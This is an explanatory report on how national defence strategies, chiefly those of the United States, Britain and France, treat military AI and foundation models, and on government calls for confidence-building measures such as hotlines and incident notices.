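# Artificial intelligence in national defence strategies, and government calls for confidence-building measures

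## What defence strategies, foundation models and confidence-building measures are

A defence strategy is a government document that sets out what the country's armed forces are for, which threats they should prepare for and which technologies the state plans to invest in. Artificial intelligence (AI) became prominent in these documents only after 2017. In April of that year, the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, a team to speed up its use of machine learning, and in July China published a national AI plan that covered security as well as the economy. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023.

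Some of the governments that spend this money also fear that AI could start or worsen a war by mistake. They have called for confidence-building measures, which are mostly voluntary steps such as hotlines and advance notices. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, August 2023) is the proceedings of a workshop led by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. It found that most governments had "not fully grappled" with military AI, much less with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Testing that judgement requires knowing what sort of text each government has written, because a statement in a directive carries more weight than the same statement in a white paper.

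### Kinds of defence planning document

A defence planning document is any official text that sets a country's defence aims or rules. The broadest kind is the national defence strategy, which many governments publish as a white paper (a policy statement for parliament and the public).

In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section requires the secretary to deliver a defence strategy every four years in January, or as soon as possible after a presidential election brings in a new secretary. The strategy must cover the department's priority missions, the assumed threats, the size and shape of the forces and the main investments of the next five years. As of late 2024, the required contents included technological innovation but did not mention AI by name. Events can still delay publication. According to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from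 the Washington research institute CSIS, the Biden administration took a year and a half because Russia's invasion of Ukraine forced a rewrite, while the second Trump administration published its strategy on 23 January 2026.

In the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, the secretary orders every part of the department to adhere to the strategy. (The Trump administration uses the name Department of War for what is still legally the Department of Defense.) But CSIS considers the strategy a second policy document, after the president's national security strategy, and not a plan for implementation. It also contains few numbers. The order therefore leaves officials a great deal of room in how they follow it.

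A defence AI strategy is a narrower document, written by a defence ministry or an alliance, that covers only AI. A ministry generally renews it when it chooses, so the text can quickly fall behind the technology. Britain, for example, published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. A strategy has more force when the ministry attaches a budget or a deadline to it, because these oblige someone to act, while principles guide only people who already want guidance.

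A directive is closer to law inside the ministry. Under the US Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs how the department issues such documents, a directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities, usually in no more than twelve pages and without procedures. Generally, only the secretary or deputy secretary may sign one. Instructions, which senior officials sign for their own fields, may add general procedures, and manuals add detailed ones. The responsible office must review each document every year and should reissue or cancel it within ten years.

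The most important example for AI is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as summarised by The Cove, an Australian Army website. The department applies the directive to its own offices, the military services and the combatant commands. Rules for the public or for other agencies have to go into the Code of Federal Regulations, so a directive affects a software company only through its contract with the department, if at all. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* records that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The department's own rules already required a yearly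 check, so the main changes are that the order comes from the president and gives the pace of AI as its reason.

Doctrine is the armed forces' own guidance on how to fight. Military staffs write it, military schools teach it, and commanders use judgement in following it. It tends to be published after units already need it. For example, an article on The Cove offers Australian units five sets of draft procedures for AI-assisted targeting that the formal doctrine process had not yet released.

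### Foundation models, task-specific AI and autonomous weapons

Most older military AI does a single job. In Project Maven, the Pentagon, initially working with Google, used neural networks to recognise and classify types of target in large volumes of battlefield data. An image classifier like this can assign a vehicle to one of the categories its developers trained it on, but it cannot write an intelligence report.

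A foundation model has both uses and many others. Developers train it on very large amounts of data, mostly by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict a missing piece of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. They or their customers then adapt it to particular tasks, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Large language models are the best-known kind of foundation model. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or code, and most of it runs on foundation models. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that people use several of these terms interchangeably and that the boundaries between them are imprecise.

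Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a foundation model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. A more everyday military use of AI is writing software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's chief information officer approved guidance for this use, in force since 8 September 2026.

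An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is a working definition, because international forums have not agreed on one (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A likely future example, according to Mishra and colleagues, is a loitering munition (a flying weapon that waits over an area for a target) that can reorder its targets as the fighting changes.

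Autonomous weapons and military AI overlap, but neither category contains the other. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) treats autonomous weapons as a small but important subset of military AI. However, a Pentagon official told Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that some autonomous weapons will contain no AI. Much military AI does not itself use force. Decision-support systems, for example, give commanders information, options or recommendations. Ukraine used one, Palantir's MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence on Russian positions.

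These distinctions determine which rules apply. A ministry can regulate autonomous weapons strictly without regulating the language model that drafts options for a commander. Shoker and colleagues found the same gap in the United Nations talks on conventional weapons. Diplomats there discuss weapons, and generative AI is not obviously a weapon, although it can influence the course of a conflict.

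### Confidence-building measures

Military preparations can be mistaken for the start of an attack. During the Cold War, these included military exercises, troop movements near borders and uncoordinated manoeuvres at sea (Global Partners Digital, 2019). If the other side mobilised in response, the crisis could become more violent without either government intending it, which strategists call inadvertent escalation.

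A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to make their conduct more predictable and so reduce the risk of conflict through misunderstanding. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) stresses that a government chooses which measures to commit to and can adopt them alone or with others. The states involved need a shared wish to avoid escalation, which no procedure can create, but they do not need equal forces or a shared view of the situation.

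The best-known early measures were bilateral. The Hotline Agreement of 1963, signed the year after the Cuban missile crisis, gave the American and Soviet leaders two telegraph circuits, one by wire and one by radio, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which restricted what their forces could do in international waters and provided for notice of naval exercises.

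The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and admit observers, all voluntarily. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how the European measures then became stricter. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification and tied limits on troop numbers in an activity to advance notice. The Vienna Document of 1990 introduced on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information. Its 1999 version also limited how many activities with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three years.

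An arms control treaty legally binds its parties and usually limits the weapons they may hold. Most CBMs do not limit weapons but make it easier for states to see what each other's militaries are doing. Shoker and colleagues argue that CBMs are easier to negotiate and change than treaties. They are also easier to abandon, although Puscas reports stern political reactions when a state abruptly dropped a long-standing practice.

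Arms control and confidence-building measures (CBMs) overlap. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, an arms control treaty, obliged its members to exchange data on troop movements, which is a classic CBM. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General described voluntary measures as a possible baseline for binding ones. In the talks on autonomous weapons, some states insist that CBMs must not replace a treaty, while others regard them as a goal in their own right.

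UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* contains a repository of tried measures under five headings: communication and coordination, observation and verification, military constraints, training and education, and cooperation and integration. Shoker and colleagues drew on that list for AI but sorted their measures into four categories, which they admit overlap:

- Communication and coordination covers hotlines, named points of contact and advance notice of exercises or missile tests. An incident channel, an agreed line by which one government tells another of a serious AI incident, would belong here.
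- Observation and verification means that foreign officers watch an exercise or the demonstration of a new weapon, or that inspectors check what a state has declared.
- Cooperation and integration includes joint exercises, joint crisis-management centres and joint investigations of accidents.
- Transparency means that a government or a company publishes information about its systems, for instance what an AI model can do and where it fails.

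The workshop's version has no heading for constraints, the measures closest to arms control, such as holding smaller exercises or taking forces off alert. The UN list has no heading for transparency and places the exchange of doctrine and defence policy papers under communication. A government that shares its defence AI strategy with other states has therefore already taken a small confidence-building step, whether or not it calls for any others.

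### Four questions for every document

Documents of such different rank and length are hard to compare unless the reader asks the same things of each.

1. What gains do its authors expect from AI? Faster decisions, more accurate targeting and fewer people for the same work are typical answers.
2. Which risks do they name? Fear of a rival's AI and fear that one's own will fail can push policy in opposite directions, so the answer has to keep them apart.
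3. Do they name foundation models, and do they attach money, duties or rules to them? A ministry that merely lists generative AI among emerging technologies has committed itself to nothing. It has done more if it sets a budget, gives a particular office a task or demands assurance, meaning the testing, evidence and approvals that justify relying on a system before and during its use.
4. Do they ask for confidence-building measures? Support for general principles is weak evidence. Governments can express it at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, or by endorsing the US-led, non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of the same year. A request for a specific measure, addressed to other states, is stronger.

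Secrecy leaves the largest gap in the answers. American law requires both a classified and an unclassified version of the defence strategy, and the unclassified version may not be just a summary of the classified one. CSIS still describes the public versions as unclassified summaries, and it could not establish whether a classified version of the 2026 strategy exists. The public texts have also become shorter, from an average of 86 pages for the reviews that preceded the present series to 18. Below the level of the strategy, the Department of War lists a classified directive on its public website with details such as its number, date, unclassified title and responsible office, but without its text. It does not make the secretary's policy memorandums public there. The absence of foundation models from a strategy is therefore weak evidence that no rule on them exists, because the rule may be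 in a classified annex or in a technical notice like the one on AI-assisted software.

Chinese military texts use a term translated as "intelligentization", which Mishra and colleagues describe as the adoption of AI and advanced technologies. The term is broader than "AI" and much broader than "foundation models", and a search for either English term can miss texts that use it.

The same problem arises within English. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that writers routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and now "agentic warfare" as well. Puscas recounts that European governments faced this difficulty in cyber security in 2013 and agreed to exchange lists of their national terms, which was itself a confidence-building measure. In military AI, rules on "generative AI" or "large language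 models" affect foundation models even if they never use that term, and a government that proposes "risk reduction" may be asking for a confidence-building measure such as a hotline.

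## How United States defence documents treat AI

Between 2023 and 2026, the American defence department went from studying language models to ordering that its staff get the newest ones within a month. The Biden administration issued a data and AI strategy in November 2023 and a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Under President Trump, the department issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 and a general National Defense Strategy two weeks later.

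### The Biden administration's documents

The 2023 Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy replaced an AI strategy from 2018 and a data strategy from 2020. According to the strategy, AI would bring "decision advantage", meaning that commanders would understand and act on a situation sooner and better than their opponents. Most of the strategy concerns what has to be in place first. It contains a pyramid with good data at the base, analysis above it and responsible AI at the top. On this reasoning, a department with scattered and badly labelled data will get little from AI, however good the models are.

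The strategy set no separate rules for large language models, although ChatGPT had been out for almost a year. The department had given that subject to Task Force Lima, which it formed in August 2023 to study the uses and risks of generative AI. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, said when presenting the strategy that most commercial products based on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI. The judgement that Shoker and colleagues published, also in August 2023, was about right for the United States, since the government had noticed the problem but had not yet decided what to do about it.

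President Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024 focused on frontier models, which he wanted agencies to adopt faster. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, it required minimum practices, including testing and a risk assessment, although agencies could waive these. The memorandum also directed the State Department to produce a strategy on international AI norms, with guidance on engaging competitors. This came closer to confidence-building than anything in the 2023 strategy, but it included no request to other governments.

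Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025 and, in Executive Order 14179, told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. That included the memorandum, so its standing has been doubtful since then. The Department of the Air Force has listed the framework among its AI references, but this does not show that anyone still applies it.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War issued three coordinated memorandums on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) treats as a single "wartime-speed" programme. The most relevant here, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), sets out the department's whole approach in six pages, plus at least one classified annex. Although it is titled a strategy, much of it works like an order. Secretary Pete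 Hegseth writes in the first person, uses the words "I direct" fourteen times, and names offices and deadlines.

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force. Staff are to rebuild procedures as they would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to existing work. He expects this to make forces "more lethal and efficient" and to extend the lead over adversaries. He attributes that lead to American computing power, models, entrepreneurs and capital markets, and to combat data from two decades of operations. In the memo, he promises "substantial resources" for computing but gives no sum.

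Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are to show the way:

| Project | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with and against AI, test them and expand the ones that work |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) help to manage battles and support decisions, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes |
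| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster development and use of AI-enabled simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence becomes new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence moves from static postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Three million civilian and military staff get leading American models, at all classification levels |
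| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A method for building and deploying agents for administrative work |

GenAI.mil depends on foundation models, and so do the two agent projects, given current technology. But Hegseth never uses the terms "foundation model" or "large language model" in the memo. He writes "frontier AI models" once and otherwise "AI models".

#### How fast new models must arrive

Under the heading "AI Model Parity", Hegseth tells the department's central AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers so that the latest models are ready for use within 30 days of their public release. The department will treat this as "a primary procurement criterion", so a company that can't get its model onto classified networks quickly is at a disadvantage, even if the model is excellent.

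Thirty days is very little time for the department to make a new model available to staff, because it normally has to install the model on its own networks, obtain a security approval known as an authorization to operate, and test it first. Hegseth lists these approvals, along with testing and certification, contracting and hiring, among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. The CDAO may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering.

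Each military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven, and the CDAO ranks these by speed and impact. Service chiefs and combatant commanders also had 30 days to appoint an AI integration lead. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a review of their funding.

#### What suppliers must accept

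Hegseth makes three demands of companies. Their products must have open, documented interfaces, so that another firm can replace a component without the main contractor's help. Their models must be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and the CDAO had 90 days to work out how to measure this. Finally, the department does not want models whose usage policies could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add standard "any lawful use" language to all the department's contracts for AI services.

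#### Who is answerable, and for what

Each project has a single accountable leader and a sponsoring organisation. The leaders demonstrate their progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they had six months to get a first version to users. CDAO's leadership page from the spring of 2026 lists Cameron Stanley as head of the office and says his deputy, Andrew Mapes, oversees the seven projects. A senior Joint Staff official reports to Hegseth each quarter on how the services are working AI into their plans for fighting.

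These people are accountable mainly for delivery. The measures Hegseth orders are deployment speed, the length of operational cycles, how much staff use the systems, and the systems' effect on missions. Future funding depends largely on the last two. None of these measures counts errors, accidents or systems that a unit had to withdraw, and the memo does not require anyone to report them. A model that gives bad advice could lower the score for mission impact, but only if somebody notices that the advice was bad.

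#### What counts as a risk

The word "race" occurs five times in the memo and "risk" three times. Two of the uses of "risk" are in one sentence, where Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth therefore recognises that the department's own AI may fail but considers falling behind the greater danger, a trade-off rarely stated so openly in official texts.

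The document does not mention other risks, including the possibility that AI could escalate a crisis. The verb "escalate" appears twice, both times meaning to refer a bureaucratic dispute to a superior. "Human" appears only in a quotation from Executive Order 14179 about "human flourishing". Hegseth wants to use the capabilities and insights of allies, but he does not ask adversaries for anything, such as a hotline, notice of incidents or an exchange of information. The document also does not mention the Political Declaration, which the United States had launched three years earlier.

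Other rules apply alongside the memo. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, by the naval engineering officer Sean Courtney, offers a framework for managers who have to satisfy both the memo's demands for speed and binding provisions of the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive those provisions, because they are in an act of Congress. More detailed rules have followed. On 31 August 2026, Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies signed "Accelerated Mission Software", the guidance on AI-assisted programming that Harper reported. It sets procedures for one use of generative AI but does not appear in any strategy.

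### The National Defense Strategy

DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'* (2026) found noticeably fewer references to technology in the general strategy of 23 January 2026 than in its recent predecessors. The strategy prioritises protecting American territory, strengthening the arms industry, and what CSIS summarises as hemispheric security, "warrior ethos" and the shifting of burdens to allies. It gives little hint that the same secretary had, a fortnight earlier, told every part of the department to reorganise itself around AI.

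The strategy may contain little about AI because the AI memo had just come out and there was no need to repeat it. It may also be because the public version is only a summary. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* gives this as the reason for the lack of detail. A comparison of countries by their general defence strategies alone would wrongly rank the United States among the governments with little interest in military AI. American policy on the subject is found in the AI memo and, below it, in the directives and contracts.

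### Directive 3000.09 and language models

The 2023 directive defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human help. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon works as intended, including against an enemy who adapts. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, and the directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or cyber tools.

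The department issued the directive in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, and it contains no rules specific to language models. But the definition depends on function, so the kind of software makes no difference. The directive would apply to a drone that used a language model to choose and attack its own targets. The two reviews would not be required if the same model ranked targets on a screen for an officer who then ordered the strike, because it would then be a decision-support system.

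The Agent Network project does not fall clearly on either side of this line. It is meant to help at every stage from the campaign plan to the strike, and a person may still approve each attack. But an officer who has only a few seconds to review each of many recommendations may be approving them without really judging them. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the design of weapons, but whether the officer had enough time and information to disagree with the software depends on many factors outside the weapon.

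In June 2026 President Trump allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. It is uncertain whether the department has issued a new text since then, and until it does, the 2023 version applies. In July Just Security argued for updating the existing definitions rather than starting afresh. The Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive parts of the directive, because it is departmental policy and not a statute, but nothing indicates that the board has done so.

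On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two months later the leaders of Project Agincourt, which Owen West heads, issued a memo with near-term deadlines for setting up the command. The directive would apply to the new command as it does to the others.

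### Anthropic and rules set by contract

If a language model falls outside the directive, the department's contract with the supplier may contain the most specific rules on its use. Companies usually sell their models with a usage policy. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would not let the department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to any lawful use, a condition that Hegseth's memo makes standard.

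The negotiations failed in early 2026, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with the company.

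Anthropic sued in two courts and has so far won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita F. Lin, in California, permanently blocked the measures before her. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. The department could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

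On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department. It held that a statute on federal supply chain security allowed the secretary to blacklist Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds. The majority saw "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing mainly that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

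The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing could still end in the department's favour.

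Neither ruling obliges the department to buy a model on the seller's terms. The department has a reasonable case. Congress and the courts decide what a military may do, and a commander needs to know that a tool will not become unavailable mid-operation because a company reads its own policy differently. The case for Anthropic's limits is that the law was written for slower and less capable technology. Much surveillance is lawful mainly because nobody could previously do it on a large scale, and no American statute bans autonomous weapons.

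Contracts are a poor source for establishing what rules the United States has for foundation models. Many of their terms are not public, they can change at each renewal, and foreign governments have no practical way to check them. Once "any lawful use" is the standard term, the only remaining limits are the law and the department's own policy, and the department can rewrite that policy by itself.

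### "Super Intelligence" and word searches

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) notes that the order sets agencies no deadline for the change, so a government page that still uses "AI" does not violate it.

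The order changes the name but keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A Pentagon document from October 2026 or later may therefore use "superintelligence" to refer to an image classifier, although the word ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect well beyond human abilities. Experts quoted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) call the term more aspirational than accurate.

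The order also leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and other documents unchanged unless someone amends them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The January memo is therefore still an "Artificial Intelligence Strategy", although the office that carries it out, the CDAO, was renamed on 13 November. It is now the Super Intelligence Office, with a new website, and its mission is an "SI-First" military, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

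A search for "AI" in American defence documents will find nearly everything up to September 2026 and a shrinking share after that. Counting the results over time would suggest that interest in AI collapsed in the autumn of 2026, when the department was in fact expanding its programmes. A search for "Super Intelligence" alone misses the January memo, Directive 3000.09 and the laws. Many new texts use both terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) cites a State Department page that introduces a programme as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

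Congress may keep the older term too. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier models that approach or reach real superintelligence. A defence act and the directive that implements it could then use different words for the same systems. The president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, which could change the term's meaning again. For now, a careful researcher has to search for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "Super Intelligence", "superintelligence", "SI" and the old and new names of the office, and then read the results.

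When the office took its new name, Stanley said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". A foreign analyst who knows the executive order will read this as a statement about AI in general, but one who does not could take it as an announcement that the United States has, or is about to have, something far more powerful. Confidence-building measures are meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, and an exchange of definitions would take very little effort.

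Outsiders have had less information since the change. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the department to publish more about the office, as the CDAO used to do.

### The argument over speed

Michael has argued that the department has used too little AI in the past and now needs to bring it quickly to the whole workforce, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). The paper gives as an example the planned use of Grok, a commercial language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on both classified and unclassified networks. The "imperfect alignment" sentence contains the department's other reason for haste, which is that waiting also harms its forces if an adversary learns faster.

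Those who want more caution have two main objections. One is that the models are not reliable enough. Hicks said this about most commercial products in 2023, and Anthropic said it about frontier models in fully autonomous weapons in 2026. Models improved greatly between those dates, but this weakens Hicks's statement more than Anthropic's, because nobody is in place to catch an error when a weapon chooses its own targets.

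The other objection is that there may not be enough time for testing. Test results for one model do not carry over safely to its successor, which may be better on average and still fail where the earlier one did not. If the department replaces its models within 30 days of every release, the testers have to start again each time. Defense Secretary Hegseth has also listed testing among the possible blockers. His answer is in effect to test models in use. Small teams give operators a system, collect their reactions within days and correct it. Open interfaces help because a unit can remove a bad model as quickly as it installed it.

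That answer is fairly convincing for office work, where a clerk who gets a wrong summary from GenAI.mil can report it and the damage is small. It is much weaker for software that interprets an adversary's movements in a crisis, to which the January memo applies the same 30-day target. Crises are rare, so operators get little of the feedback the method depends on, and the first serious error may lead the other side to mobilise.

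The administration is also wary of international governance of AI. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, Wiley reports. Countries could set up a hotline or notify each other of incidents without such a structure, so the speech does not rule out either measure.

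## How Britain, France, NATO and other allies treat AI

Like Hegseth, Britain's defence leaders want to get the newest commercial models onto military networks as soon as they can. But their ministry also has a directive with more than 30 pages on what staff must show before they rely on an AI system. France has invested in a defence AI agency and French suppliers. NATO has an AI strategy and six principles, which its members must put into practice themselves.

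### Britain from 2022 to 2025

In *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, his statement presenting the 2022 strategy to Parliament, defence procurement minister Quin promised to modernise the forces rapidly and "secure our military edge". *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy overview 2022*, by the British defence industry's trade body ADS, lists four objectives: to make the ministry "AI ready", to adopt AI at pace and scale, to strengthen the country's AI industry, and to shape AI worldwide in favour of security, stability and democratic values. Because companies lead the field, the ministry planned to use existing products with little or no adaptation where it could. This approach suits foundation models, which a defence ministry is far more likely to buy than to train.

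In the strategy, the UK government describes AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn to do so from data. This definition is broad enough to include language models. A companion policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls AI a "family of general-purpose technologies" and sets five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

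British security policy first named foundation models in March 2023, when the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the government's whole foreign and security policy, announced a taskforce on them. The 2023 workshop praised this step. The taskforce was part of the technology department, not the defence ministry. It later grew into what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government.

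Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 made AI much more central to military planning. It argued that whoever gets new technology to the troops fastest will win. According to the House of Lords Library, the army, navy and air force are all to operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment. The review also recommended a Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that any suitable weapon can attack a target found by any sensor.

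### Britain in 2026

On 10 June 2026 John Healey (then defence secretary), the chief of the defence staff and three other senior leaders wrote to everyone in the Ministry of Defence. In the letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they write that the capabilities of AI models double every four months and that Britain will lose its operational advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries. They ask staff to give up "scepticism and occasional use", and promise to include AI in civil servants' annual objectives and in every major exercise.

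The leaders are more explicit than Hegseth about foundation models. They aim to make "Frontier AI models" available at all levels of classification, work with the American government on access to American models, and explore with the AI Security Institute how to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". They set no deadline for these aims, so the British commitment is less firm than the American 30-day target.

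The money is in the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, also of 2026. Over four years, it provides:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), which reports directly to the chief of the defence staff and works in sprints of six to nine months on planning, drone swarms, intelligence and the electromagnetic environment
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, the ministry's programme for decision-support applications, and related work
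- £80 million for software that helps army commanders to decide faster
- £20 million for processing the data from underwater surveillance

These four items add up to £300 million, less than a fifth of what the plan gives to the Type 31 frigate. This total excludes much of the spending on AI, which is inside larger programmes such as the £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web.

Project FRONTIER is meant to prepare the ministry for "Transformational AI", which the plan's AI chapter does not define. The same chapter mentions "agentic AI" for office work, while the June letter refers to "Frontier AI models" and the ministry's directive to "Large Language Models". A search for "foundation model" would miss all of these passages. techUK (2026), an industry body, describes language models that already interpret wargame results, sift reconnaissance data and answer staff questions about procurement rules,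 and says that governance has not kept up.

British leaders mostly fear adopting AI too slowly. At London Tech Week in June, the chief of the defence staff, Sir Richard Knighton, said the forces would have a clear advantage if they could exploit new models "every six months or quicker", and would lose if they could not, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. British leaders also worry about depending on the United States. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe anxiety in Westminster about an American "kill switch", meaning Washington's ability to cut off technology that British forces rely on.

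In March 2026 the British government directed departments to favour domestic suppliers of AI, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). Yet the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a partnership in August that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced another with the United States on AI and autonomy. Favouring domestic suppliers and forming foreign partnerships each make sense on their own, but a ministry that wants frontier models this year has little choice except to buy American ones.

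Neither the June letter nor the directive contains a request to a rival power. The leaders promise that British analysts will assess how AI affects the risks and opportunities of deterrence, but this involves no exchange with anyone else. Britain makes its international proposals through diplomacy, most recently by proposing a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

### France

French policy rests on a 2019 warning from an armed forces ministry task force that France would miss a major technological turning point and lose operational advantage if it failed to adopt AI. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project commissioned by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found that France publicly justifies military AI on the grounds of effectiveness in battle, protection of its own forces and compliance with humanitarian law. The wider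 context, set out in the national strategic review of July 2025, is preparation for a possible major war in Europe by 2030.

In 2024 France's defence ministry founded an AI agency, AMIAD, to coordinate and speed up its work on AI. The agency's reported projects include AI for jamming systems and a supercomputer acquired with HP and Orange. France plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. The French defence procurement agency has a €50 million contract with Airbus to build AI into weapons, information, communication and cyber security systems.

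In January 2026, Reuters reported a framework agreement between France's defence ministry and Mistral AI, the leading French developer of language models. Mistral, which had already formed a partnership with the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, is to provide foundation models, software and services under AMIAD's oversight. According to Grantland and colleagues, the integration begins with maritime surveillance and then moves to intelligence, cyber operations and networks. The agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it shows that the ministry firmly intends to use the models but not how many units will use them.

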